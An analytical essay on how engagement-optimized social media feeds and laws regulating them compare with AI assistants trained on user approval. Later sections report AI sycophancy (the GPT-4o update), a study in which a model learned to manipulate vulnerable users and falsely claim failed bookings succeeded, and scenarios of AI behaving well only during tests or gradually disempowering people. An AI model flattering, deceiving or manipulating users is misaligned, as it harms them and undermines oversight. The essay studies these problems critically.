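The legal scholar Calvert explains in *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (2026) that Judge Gonzalez Rogers approved the agreement and that Meta's obligations last ten years. Florida rejected the agreement as too lenient. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) notes that the settlement does not end the lawsuits by individuals and school districts.

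Published totals range from $17 billion to $18 billion. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* reports that New Jersey gave a maximum of $17.1 billion and a minimum of $12.1 billion. Much of the uncertainty comes from about $5.3 billion that Meta will pay only if Google and TikTok adopt similar time limits, night blocks and age checks. If they do, some of Meta's restrictions would also tighten, with the daily limit falling to one hour and the night block running from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

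A company that restrains itself alone loses teenagers to its competitors. People who quit Instagram in the 2020 election experiments switched to other apps, and a limit on Meta's apps alone could have the same result. Meta's offer to pay more if its competitors change is meant to solve that problem, because each company has less to lose from restraint when the others agree to it.

The parental lock should make Meta's daily limit stronger than TikTok's, which teenagers could lift themselves. But teenagers on TikTok averaged less than two hours a day even before TikTok introduced its limit. If teenagers use Meta's two apps for about as long, Meta's limit will affect only the heavier users. The optional feed will probably matter less, since very few people hid like counts when Meta made that optional.

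### Keeping children out

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required the main social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop anyone under 16 from holding an account, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. Parents can't consent on a child's behalf, and the law does not punish children or parents who get around it.

Platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, according to the government's first figures, from January 2026. That is more than two for every Australian aged 10 to 15, so many must have been second accounts or accounts on several platforms. The figure shows that companies acted, but not how many children stopped using the apps, since a child can open a new account with a false age, borrow a parent's, or watch YouTube without logging in. It also doesn't measure sleep or mood. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, has commissioned an evaluation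 with outside academics that will follow children and parents for at least two years.

If enough children leave the platforms, Australia could provide a kind of evidence that deactivation experiments can't, because a national age limit removes most of a child's friends along with her. But the law took effect everywhere in Australia on the same day, so there is no group of Australian 14-year-olds outside the law to serve as a comparison. Researchers will have to compare them with earlier cohorts, with children abroad, or with Australians just over 16, whose own social lives may change when their younger friends leave.

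Other governments moved toward age limits before anyone could have known whether Australia's helped. Denmark's government reached a political agreement on a minimum age of 15 in November 2025, and France's National Assembly voted for the same age in January 2026. Spain's prime minister proposed a minimum of 16 in February 2026, and Malaysia also announced a minimum of 16. All of this happened within about three months of the date Australia's limit took effect.

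An age limit does not change the feed for users above the limit. An Australian can open an account the day she turns 16 and get the same ranking that the law had kept from her until then.

### Laws aimed at ranking

New York and California have tried to regulate how platforms rank posts. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, signed in June 2024, prohibits platforms from giving anyone under 18 an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent, defined as one that selects or orders users' posts by information associated with the viewer or the viewer's device. Platforms may still show minors posts from accounts they follow, newest first. The Act also bars platforms from sending minors notifications about addictive feeds between midnight and 6 a.m. without a parent's consent, and allows penalties of up to $5,000 per violation.

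The Act left it to the state's attorney general to decide how companies should establish a user's age and obtain consent. In September 2025, she proposed rules that would apply the law to platforms whose users spend at least a fifth of their time on addictive feeds. The prohibition takes effect 180 days after the rules become final.

California's SB 976, signed in September 2024, has a similar definition. The law at first applies only when a company actually knows that a user is a minor, but from January 2027 companies must take steps to determine which users are minors. The trade group NetChoice sued to block it. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, left the restriction on feeds in place and said it was too early to rule on the age checks, but blocked a requirement to hide like counts from minors by default. Meta, Google and TikTok then filed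 their own lawsuits against the law.

Both states target personalization rather than engagement. A platform could show every teenager the day's most-commented posts. This feed would fall outside the definition because it would use no information about the teenager, but it would reward provocative posts much as Facebook's formula did. A teenager who returns to a chronological feed also still follows the accounts that the old ranking led her to follow, and on X those follows seemed to preserve much of the ranking's effect.

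Newer state laws mostly do not regulate ranking. Virginia passed a default limit of one hour a day per app for users under 16, which NetChoice also challenged in court. California, Minnesota and New York have passed laws that require warning labels.

### Is ranking speech?

The First Amendment restricts the government's power to control speech, including the selection of other people's words. A state can't order a newspaper to print a politician's reply, for example. A law that tells a company how to rank posts has to pass a demanding test if a feed is like a newspaper's choice of articles, but legislatures have more freedom if the feed is closer to an automatic response to what users click on.

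In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court reviewed Florida and Texas laws that limited how platforms could remove or demote posts. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. The majority also wrote that a platform engages in protected expression when it applies its own content standards to decide what appears in a feed such as Facebook's.

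The majority said in a footnote that it was not addressing feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave, without regard to any content standards. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether software that only shows users what it predicts they will like expresses any of the company's ideas.

Real feeds both rank posts by predicted responses and filter them under the company's own rules, as X's does. A company could therefore cite its content standards to defend the whole ranking, while one that had no standards and only maximized clicks might have the weakest claim to protection. The Ninth Circuit did not decide which description fits. It reasoned that the answer depends on how each company's algorithm works, so a trade group could not argue the point for all its members at once, which is why the companies' own lawsuits matter.

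A company that convinces a court that its recommendations are its own speech may weaken its defense under Section 230. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a mother sued after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a choking challenge that TikTok had recommended to her. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia reasoned from *Moody* that recommendations are TikTok's own speech, and that Section 230 protects companies only from liability for other people's speech. The appeals court in the Charleston church case reached the opposite result because it saw arranging posts as part of publishing them. The companies' two positions aren't strictly inconsistent, because a publisher's choice of other people's work can be both expressive and immune from suit. But until the Supreme Court settles the conflict, whether Section 230 protects a recommendation may depend on where in the country the case is heard.

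Settlements avoid the constitutional question, because a company can agree to what a legislature could not impose. Less than a year after the Ninth Circuit blocked California's rule on like counts, Meta agreed with California and the other states to hide like counts from teenagers. Calvert reports the complaint that this amounts to regulation by lawsuit. The settlement gave the states a remedy quickly, but it binds only Meta and will expire.

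### Europe's duties on recommender systems

The European Union, where the First Amendment does not apply, regulates ranking directly through its Digital Services Act. Every platform must explain in its terms and conditions the main factors its recommender system uses. The largest platforms must also offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling. They must assess whether their systems threaten users' wellbeing or children's rights and reduce the risks they find, if necessary by changing their algorithms. Fines can reach 6 percent of worldwide annual revenue.

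The Act also requires platforms to keep minors safe. In July 2025 the European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, published non-binding guidelines on how to comply. It advised platforms to give more weight to what children say they want to see than to what their behavior implies. The Commission is therefore asking platforms to put endorsed preferences ahead of engagement.

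The Commission's case against TikTok is the main test of how far these duties go. In 2024 TikTok agreed to end a program that gave EU users points for activities such as watching videos. In February 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that the main app's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalized recommendations broke the law, because TikTok had not properly assessed or reduced the risk of compulsive use. It suggested that TikTok phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender system. TikTok rejected the preliminary findings, which did not require it to change anything. A company can respond to such findings before the Commission decides, or offer binding commitments that end the case.

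The Commission has also planned a Digital Fairness Act, which would extend consumer law to addictive design and manipulative interfaces. The Commission's work program scheduled the proposal for the end of 2026, and the European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text. Parliament went further in November 2025, when it passed a non-binding resolution calling for a ban on engagement-based recommendations for minors.

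### How few measures touch the objective

| Measure | What it mainly changes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles verdict | Cost of harm | Meta and YouTube have appealed |
| New Mexico penalties and order | Cost of harm, interface | Meta said it would appeal |
| Settlement with 47 states | Interface, cost of harm | Approved for ten years |
| Australia's minimum age | Who may use the product | In effect since December 2025 |
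| New York's SAFE for Kids Act | The data that ranking may use | Prohibition starts 180 days after final rules |
| California's SB 976 | The data that ranking may use, interface | Ninth Circuit upheld most of it in September 2025; companies sued again |
| EU Digital Services Act | Interface, and potentially the objective | In force; preliminary findings against TikTok |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Interface | Planned |

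None of the binding rules in the table directly specifies what a company's ranking should maximize. The Digital Services Act comes closest, because the Commission could find that a risk to users requires a different objective. New York and California limit the information a ranking can use, but a company may still optimize for engagement using the remaining information.

Making harm more expensive for companies could indirectly change what their feeds optimize for, if managers came to expect that a more compulsive feed would bring more lawsuits. The payments agreed so far create only a weak incentive. The amount Meta owes the states depends partly on whether Google and TikTok join, but not on how well teenagers sleep. Even the maximum is about $1.7 billion a year, or 3 percent of Meta's 2025 profit.

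A legislature could tie a platform's payments to results, for example by charging it according to the share of teenagers who say in an independent survey that they lost sleep because of it. The platform would then have a reason to lower that share, which would itself be a proxy. It could do so by keeping teenagers from staying up late or by driving away the users most likely to complain.

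## Are AI assistants repeating the pattern?

An assistant such as ChatGPT writes its own answers instead of choosing among other people's posts. But companies train it partly on how people respond to its answers, so it can learn to please users much as a feed learns to hold their attention.

### From clicks to approval

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, and then to imitate good answers. After that, people compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. A separate reward model learns to give each answer a score, r, that fits those choices:

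P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

The developers then adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher. Suppose a man asks whether he should leave his job to sell hand-painted umbrellas. If raters prefer an encouraging answer to a candid one 55 percent of the time, the encouraging answer scores 0.2 points higher. Training favors the higher-scoring answer even when the difference is small, so the assistant may come to encourage nearly everyone who asks. Developers usually limit this by penalizing the assistant for drifting far from the original model.

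Training AI assistants on people's preferences treats the answer people prefer as a proxy for a good one. The best-known fault of this approach is sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them when they are wrong. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that training on preferences works well when people can judge success at once, as with working code, but less well for advice about a marriage, because the results arrive much later.

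Assistants also learn from signals that feeds mostly lack. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company rewards answers for being correct, safe and consistent with its Model Spec, a written statement of how its models should behave. YouTube uses human raters too, but nobody can mark a recommended video as correct the way a program can check a sum. OpenAI's staff still have to decide how much each signal counts, as X's staff do with replies and likes.

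In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) tested what happens when a company gives approval more weight. They say their method draws on recommender systems. Users of Meta's chatbot can react to a message with a heart, and do so about once in a thousand messages. The researchers trained a model to predict these hearts and added its predictions to existing rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (0.3). They then tried three versions on real users.

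| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score in offline tests | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a conversation, so the model learned to end conversations early. One optimized version answered a greeting with a farewell. A system trained to maximize time spent would be unlikely to do that, so optimizing approval can fail differently from optimizing engagement. The two are still related, since people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week later, which is partly why Han and colleagues chose hearts.

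### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to memory, and newer training data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new model flattered people, telling one user who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential. It also encouraged people's anger and urged them to act on impulse.

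OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model before any users see it, had generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports, citing four employees, that people in the test were also more likely to come back daily. The two-selves model predicts this mistake, because approval and return visits don't measure whether an answer helped.

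By Sunday 27 April, the company had concluded that the model was behaving badly, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, whereas Facebook took three years to stop promoting political posts based on predicted comments. Flattery is easier to notice than a bad ranking because a user can see it in a single answer and post a screenshot.

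But the version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. Sam Altman said that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, and these included the March update that was now back in use. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose that version's gains in math, science and coding. OpenAI had fixed the most obvious fault within days, but this milder one remained for months, until a less flattering default model arrived in August.

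Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". Unlike a feed that benefits its company at its users' expense, this model also violated OpenAI's own written rules. OpenAI has since promised to block releases for behavioral faults even when A/B tests look good. If it keeps that promise, it will have abandoned the practice Frances Haugen described at Facebook of letting metrics determine decisions.

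### When users wanted the old model back

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Many users were upset. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes that said GPT-4o had helped its writer with anxiety and depression. Within days, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* reports that he called people's attachment to particular models "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology.

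OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, despite what Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes as another revolt. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that their feedback had led the company to make later models warmer and their personalities more adjustable.

This resembles the resistance in Christiano's last step, but it came from people who said, apparently after some thought, that they wanted the old model. Their wishes deserve some weight, since some wanted it for creative work and others found it comforting, but the model's flattery may have helped form those wishes. OpenAI still withdrew the model, though the resistance delayed this by six months and changed the company's later products.

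### Learning whom to manipulate

Training on approval can produce worse behavior than flattery. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small open model on ratings from simulated users. A second language model played the users and rated the answers, and training made highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The researchers repeated this over several rounds in four settings:

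- **Therapy:** Users wanted approval for things like drug use or theft, and the model learned to encourage them.
- **Bookings:** The booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and the model learned to claim that it had worked.
- **Decisions:** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and the model learned to leave out the risks.
- **Politics:** Users revealed their opinions, and the model learned to agree with even the most extreme ones.

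The model had already had safety training, but the harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. The researchers then made only 2 percent of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that harmful answers could win their approval. The model learned to encourage those users and gave the rest appropriate advice. Invented approval rates show why:

| What the assistant does | Approval from the 98% | Approval from the 2% | Average approval |
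|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 80% | 20% | 78.8% |
| Encourages everyone | 20% | 90% | 21.4% |
| Encourages only the 2% | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

Targeting 2 percent of users gains only 1.4 percentage points, but the reward does not penalize it. The targeting is also hard to detect. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model that did this scored no worse than it had before training.

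Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in safety data helped little, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking people out of their trips.

No real people took part, and as in the simulations of preference shift, the researchers decided in advance that some users would reward harm. They also wrote background descriptions implying that the gameable users were gullible, although the model still learned to target these users without such descriptions. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to target people who reward bad advice, if such people exist and something in the conversation identifies them, but it doesn't show how common they are. OpenAI and Meta also combine approval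 with other rewards, which should reduce the reward for this kind of targeting, though Williams and colleagues' remedies show that combining rewards may not prevent it.

### What flattery does to people

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked 11 leading models for personal advice and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than human advisers did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the poster was not at fault in 51 percent of cases.

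In one experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. After eight rounds, those who used the sycophantic one were more convinced that they were in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9 percent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A company that compared the two chatbots by user ratings would have chosen the sycophantic one.

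The *Science* version (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published under the same title, reports three experiments with 2,405 people and reaches the same conclusion. Participants in the live experiment stated their intentions immediately after one conversation, so nobody knows whether they later apologized, or how months of such conversations would affect them. Cheng's participants liked the sycophantic chatbot, whereas many ChatGPT users ridiculed the April update, perhaps because people reward flattery only until they notice it.

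However, training on approval may not be the main cause of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Before preference training, when the models had only learned to imitate good answers, they already showed at least 92 percent of the sycophancy they showed after it. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Training on checkable tasks did not reliably prevent sycophancy either. One model, OLMo 3, agreed with users' stated opinions 82 percent of the time before its final stage, which rewarded verifiable answers, and 94 percent afterwards.

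*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) finds that two sycophantic behaviors have different origins. Models that have only learned to predict text already defer to a claim in the question, and they defer more when it comes from a professor than from an unreliable source. The tendency to drop a correct answer when the user objects mostly appears in later training. Some apparent sycophancy may therefore come from imitating how people write, which weakens the comparison with feeds. But these models learned from fixed sets of answers, while OpenAI's update added ratings from its own users, so the studies don't rule out those ratings as a cause of the events of April 2025.

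### Advertising, companions and generated video

OpenAI has commercial reasons to keep people coming back. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful.

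Advertising could add to this pressure. ChatAI's *OpenAI Pulls GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and More in Major ChatGPT Model Shift* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced ads to its Free and Go plans in February 2026. A subscriber who asks twice as many questions usually pays the same fee and costs more to serve, but a user who sees ads can bring in more money by staying longer. Ads therefore give managers a reason to keep a change that happens to prolong conversations, even if the company doesn't train its model to do so.

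A companion chatbot's product is conversation. Replika, an app for creating AI friends, used OpenAI's technology in 2020. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distressed users wrote that they needed their companions in order to manage depression and suicidal thoughts. OpenAI and Replika stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content. OpenAI has since planned to allow erotic conversations for adults in ChatGPT.

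AI companions can also help people. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026), a review by Google researchers, cites evidence that they reduce chronic loneliness in people who already have moderate social networks. It also warns that long reliance on a companion that rarely disagrees may make human relationships harder to tolerate. Users' ratings of a companion would reflect the comfort it gives much sooner than any dependence on it.

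Feeds of AI-generated video, such as OpenAI's Sora app, could combine recommender systems with generative AI. An ordinary recommender system can only choose from existing videos. A system that also generates videos could, in principle, search for whatever a particular viewer finds hardest to stop watching. It could therefore push engagement further, though cost and the quality of the generated videos would still limit it.

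### Training for wellbeing

OpenAI began studying how ChatGPT affects users' emotions much earlier in the product's life than Facebook did with its own. Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* describes two studies that OpenAI and MIT researchers published in March 2025. One surveyed 4,076 users and analyzed their conversations, and the other recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, but as with social media, unhappy people may use it more.

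OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people, and that 0.15 percent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These figures do not show that ChatGPT caused the problems. The company also added reminders to take breaks and alerts for parents whose children may be planning to harm themselves. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations.

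Anderson and colleagues want companies to go further and offer at least one mode trained for long-term wellbeing. Users could choose an assistant that carries out requests, thinks a problem through with them or challenges them, and weeks later the company would measure results such as regret and progress toward goals. The mode would be optional to avoid paternalism, but people whom a chatbot has convinced that they are geniuses are unlikely to ask it for criticism.

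Rewarding later outcomes also brings back the incentive to change users. Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether to cut off contact with her sister, and three months later she reports no regret. The assistant may have given her good advice, or it may have persuaded her that her sister was to blame.

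## Does the comparison hold for more capable AI?

The trouble with feeds may be an ordinary conflict of interest between firms and their users. Facebook's ranking kept people scrolling because Facebook wanted them to scroll, and its staff could change the ranking by editing a few weights. Similarly, a supermarket puts chocolate beside the till because tired shoppers buy it there. Some of them regret it, but the supermarket still controls its shelves. A failure to control AI would be different, because the software would be doing something its owner wanted it to stop doing.

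This is the most serious objection to the comparison, and some of the evidence fits it well. Facebook, for example, did not release a fix for ads likely to make new mothers feel bad about their bodies, because the fix would have reduced clicks. Facebook had control of the software, so better techniques for aligning AI would not have helped.

Executives disliked some of the results too. Mark Zuckerberg wanted friends and family to talk to each other, but his company's formula also rewarded political parties for attacking their rivals. A Chinese platform had celebrities tell viewers to go to bed, and more people ended up awake at night. In both cases the proxy diverged from the company's own goal as well as from what users wanted. Companies could often fix such faults once they understood them, but were slower when the fix threatened a metric they cared about.

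The slow-failure story is also compatible with machines that obey their owners. In Paul Christiano's account, companies make money by manipulating consumers, and their shareholders may be happy about it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call an economy or a state aligned to the extent that it satisfies what people want, individually or collectively. They argue that it can drift away from human interests even while each AI system inside it successfully follows instructions. A feed that does exactly what Meta asks could be a small part of that drift.

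This reply keeps the comparison intact but changes what we can learn from feeds. A company needs technical research if it can't get its software to do what it wants, but if it doesn't want what its users want, the remedy is competitors, customers who leave, or a law. Feeds are mostly evidence about companies and laws. The GPT-4o update is a better example of how developers can't reliably make AI do what they intend, because it broke OpenAI's own rules.

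### Better than what?

The Netflix engineer who commented on Vendrov and Nixon's post asked how anyone would measure whether a recommender system is aligned with its users. One reply suggested, as a minimal standard, that a system is aligned if its users are better off because it exists. Another comment noted that Netflix sells subscriptions, so it gains nothing from extra viewing in itself and is misaligned only if people pay for something they don't want. The same comment observed that people say they want uplifting documentaries and then watch crime shows. It asked whether, if Netflix recommended the documentaries and more people cancelled, that would mean they had never really wanted Netflix.

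The answer to the engineer's question depends on what one compares the system with, and feeds get a different verdict each time.

| Comparison | How a ranked feed does |
|---|---|
| A random selection of posts | Almost certainly better |
| A chronological feed | Twitter users liked the ranked feed slightly more overall, but less for political posts |
| Leaving the platform | Adults who quit Facebook felt slightly better |
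| What users would choose with more information and time | Nobody has measured this |

So a defender and a critic can both be right about the same feed. The claim that feeds are misaligned is not very informative until someone names the alternative. The engineer's question shows this, but it does not refute the claim.

Outside reference points get harder to find as AI spreads. Researchers can pay people to spend six weeks without Facebook because most of life goes on without it. If AI systems ran the banks, hospitals and courts, nobody could go six weeks without them. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that researchers lack outside reference points for many of these systems, but suggest tracking indicators such as AI's share of the economy (counted separately from labor and capital), the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, and the share of popular culture still created by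 people. These indicators are also proxies. A fall in the share of songs written by people might mean that people are losing influence over their culture, or only that listeners like the new songs.

### How feeds differ from more capable AI

Even if feeds are misaligned in some useful sense, they differ from the systems in Christiano's story. Some of these differences weaken the case for extending the comparison to more capable AI, but others support it.

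| Feeds | More capable AI | Which way the difference cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Put posts in order | Could write software, spend money and direct other AI systems | AI could do more harm |
| Stop when the company turns them off | Could do work that society can't manage without | AI could be harder to correct |
| Leave users free to quit | Could be part of every job, school and public office | AI could be harder to leave |
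| Do not hide anything from the staff who inspect them | Could behave well only during tests | AI's faults could be harder to find |
| Show items that users can judge in seconds | Could give advice that few users can check | AI's faults could last longer |
| Learn from behavior without knowing the reasons for it | Could understand what a person wants, and ask when unsure | AI could serve people better |

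Rohin Shah has argued that the core of the alignment problem is AI systems that act deliberately and make plans in unfamiliar situations, and that recommender systems don't do this. Vendrov answered that a small but growing number of them use reinforcement learning and can carry out new sequences of actions toward an objective. Shah doubted this and thought most such systems just repeat what worked in the past. YouTube and Kuaishou did train recommender systems to account for more than the user's next response, but those systems could still only choose and order videos.

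*Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) illustrates how much such limits matter with an AI police service that tries to minimize the complaints it receives by the end of each day. The service has no reason to spend a year persuading the public that complaining is pointless, because the benefit would come too late to count. It might still offer better protection to people who don't file complaints. A more general system with a longer horizon could run the persuasion campaign, or cut the funding for research into AI that would replace it. Feeds are much closer to the police service, so their record is weak evidence of how the more general system would behave.

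**Switching off.** Clarke asks what would happen if research showed that using electricity would eventually make the future worse than it could have been. People would try to modify the network or refute the research, but they probably wouldn't give up electricity. Dependence on AI could go further, because a country whose doctors and lawyers were mostly AI systems would probably close most of its medical and law schools, leaving nobody to replace those systems. Feeds have not created this kind of dependence, and a platform can go back to chronological order by changing a setting.

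Society was slow to correct feeds even though they are easy to turn off, but this doesn't show that it will fail with systems that are harder to turn off. People have less reason to hurry over a harm they can end whenever they choose. To use invented numbers, suppose a legislature waits five years for better evidence about a feed that does 10 units of harm a year. The delay allows up to 50 units of harm, and the legislature can still act afterward. If a different system has a 10 percent chance each year of becoming impossible to remove, the chance that the legislature has missed its opportunity after five years is 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 percent. A government that sensibly took its time over feeds might move much faster over a danger it believed to be permanent. It might also be slow out of habit, and we can't tell which from the history of feeds.

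**Judging the output.** In the discussion under Clarke's post, Shah pointed out that machine learning systems are easier to inspect than human minds, so replacing people with AI one at a time need not make institutions harder to understand. Another commenter replied that it is easier to learn why a newspaper editor put an article on the front page than why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a post, because one can ask the editor. One can ask a chatbot too, but its explanation may not describe what produced its answer. Bad answers can also be harder to notice than bad videos. Viewers know within seconds that a video is dull, but someone who follows poor legal advice may never find out that better advice existed.

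In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the platform fails because it can't tell whether users stay for content they value or content they find hard to resist. An assistant could ask them. If a user says she wants to be asleep by eleven, it can understand why she might object to a new episode at half past ten. A good part of what went wrong with feeds came from software that had a great deal of data on clicks and almost none on the reasons for them, and more capable AI may not have this fault.

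But a company could use AI's understanding of people for purposes they wouldn't endorse. In Christiano's voter example, a good model of Bob would help someone who wants to inform him, but also someone who only wants his vote. If a company rewards its assistant for return visits, understanding people better could make the assistant better at bringing them back. For the optimist to be right, developers would have to train AI on something closer to what people endorse, as well as make it more capable.

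### The pessimistic lesson

Pessimists begin with the fact that the feed was a weak optimizer. It chooses among posts that already exist, and many of its models predict only the user's next response. Thousands of engineers could read its logs and change its weights, yet Facebook took three years to stop promoting political posts for their predicted comments and shares. If people were that slow to correct a simple system, they will presumably do worse with AI that writes the content itself, plans months ahead and works faster than they can check.

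The arithmetic of repair supports part of this argument. When new faults appear at a steady rate, the number that remain unrepaired at any moment is:

unrepaired faults = new faults per month × average months until repair

A company that introduces 10 faults a month and takes five months to repair each one has 50 unrepaired faults at any time. If AI lets it release changes ten times as fast, and faults increase at the same rate, it will have 500. To stay at 50, it would have to cut the repair time to two weeks. AI could speed up repairs too, but some faults take a long time to show, as Facebook found when it removed its penalties on low-quality posts. If an effect takes two years to appear, better engineering won't make it appear sooner.

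People also disagreed for years about whether feeds did any harm, and Clarke expects such disagreement to get worse. If AI systems optimize the statistics by which people judge their society, those statistics will look good, and anyone who thinks something has gone wrong will have only a vague feeling to appeal to. Clarke cites a podcast's account of a year in New York when reported crime was down 80 percent, but police officers said in interviews that the real drop was about 40 percent. Investigators could discover this by talking to officers, but they might have a harder time if software had produced the figures.

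Companies that profit from a harmful system then have a reason to resist fixing it. Clarke reports that Facebook spent $17 million lobbying the US government in 2019, while regulators were considering new rules on data and misinformation. Competition can also discourage fixes, even without lobbying, because a company that gives up a useful but harmful system alone may lose customers to one that keeps it.

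Kulveit and colleagues add a reason to expect the resistance to grow. They think institutions serve people fairly well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens' taxes less, so they can more easily ignore what their citizens want. If AI did most of the work, companies and governments elsewhere could also become less responsive to people. This could happen without any AI system plotting against anyone, simply because managers had good reason to replace people with cheaper software.

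The history of feeds fits this argument better than Kulveit and colleagues say. They mention social media mainly as something society "slowly and painfully" learned to be wary of, but nearly everyone who corrected the feeds was someone the companies needed or could not replace. Employees designed the surveys, found the faults and in some cases copied the documents. Advertisers refused to appear beside certain videos, and jurors reached verdicts. A company whose ranking team consisted of AI systems might have had no whistleblowers like Frances Haugen and Arturo Béjar. Whether AI employees would report wrongdoing depends on how their developers train them, and a company could prefer ones that wouldn't.

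Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that we can rely on one institution to restrain another. If a government protects people from harmful AI-made culture by controlling what they may see, it gains power over how they understand the world. If it supports people whom AI has put out of work, they depend on it for income while it no longer depends on them for taxes. Formation Research's *Recommender Alignment for Lock-In* similarly argues that feeds could help harmful ideologies persist by keeping criticism out of view, and warns that a fix imposed by a central authority could have the same effect.

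The weakest part of the pessimistic case is the claim that feeds developed faster than people could correct them. The documents from Facebook mostly describe faults that staff had found and knew how to reduce, so the problem was that the company was unwilling to act. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario also depends on AI replacing people in almost every role, and feeds provide no evidence that it will. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios including theirs, points out that such scenarios all assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

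### Would companies fix the faults they can see?

In an online debate about AI safety, one participant expected people to notice when AI is slightly misaligned, because many machine learning researchers were already unhappy that Facebook's feed was optimized for clicks. Another replied that this prediction left out Facebook's response. Unhappy customers are bad for business, so Facebook would change the metric, and it did. Companies keep changing a product until the complaints stop, but they have no such reason to fix a fault that customers don't notice or don't trace back to the feed.

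According to this argument, fixing a feed would gradually remove its obvious faults and leave the hidden ones, and might even create new ones. The same participant suggested that Facebook had responded to misinformation by promoting official versions of events that were sometimes wrong too, and that fewer people would recognize these errors.

Some evidence fits this prediction. YouTube's cuts to conspiracy videos seem to have worked best on the topics it had publicly named, and OpenAI removed ChatGPT's most obvious flattery long before the milder kind.

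However, whether a fault is visible depends on what information the observer has. Nobody could have discovered from their own feed how common problematic use was. Meta learned it from its surveys, but people outside the company did not know. Publishing such surveys would help, though it would not reveal harms that nobody has thought to ask about.

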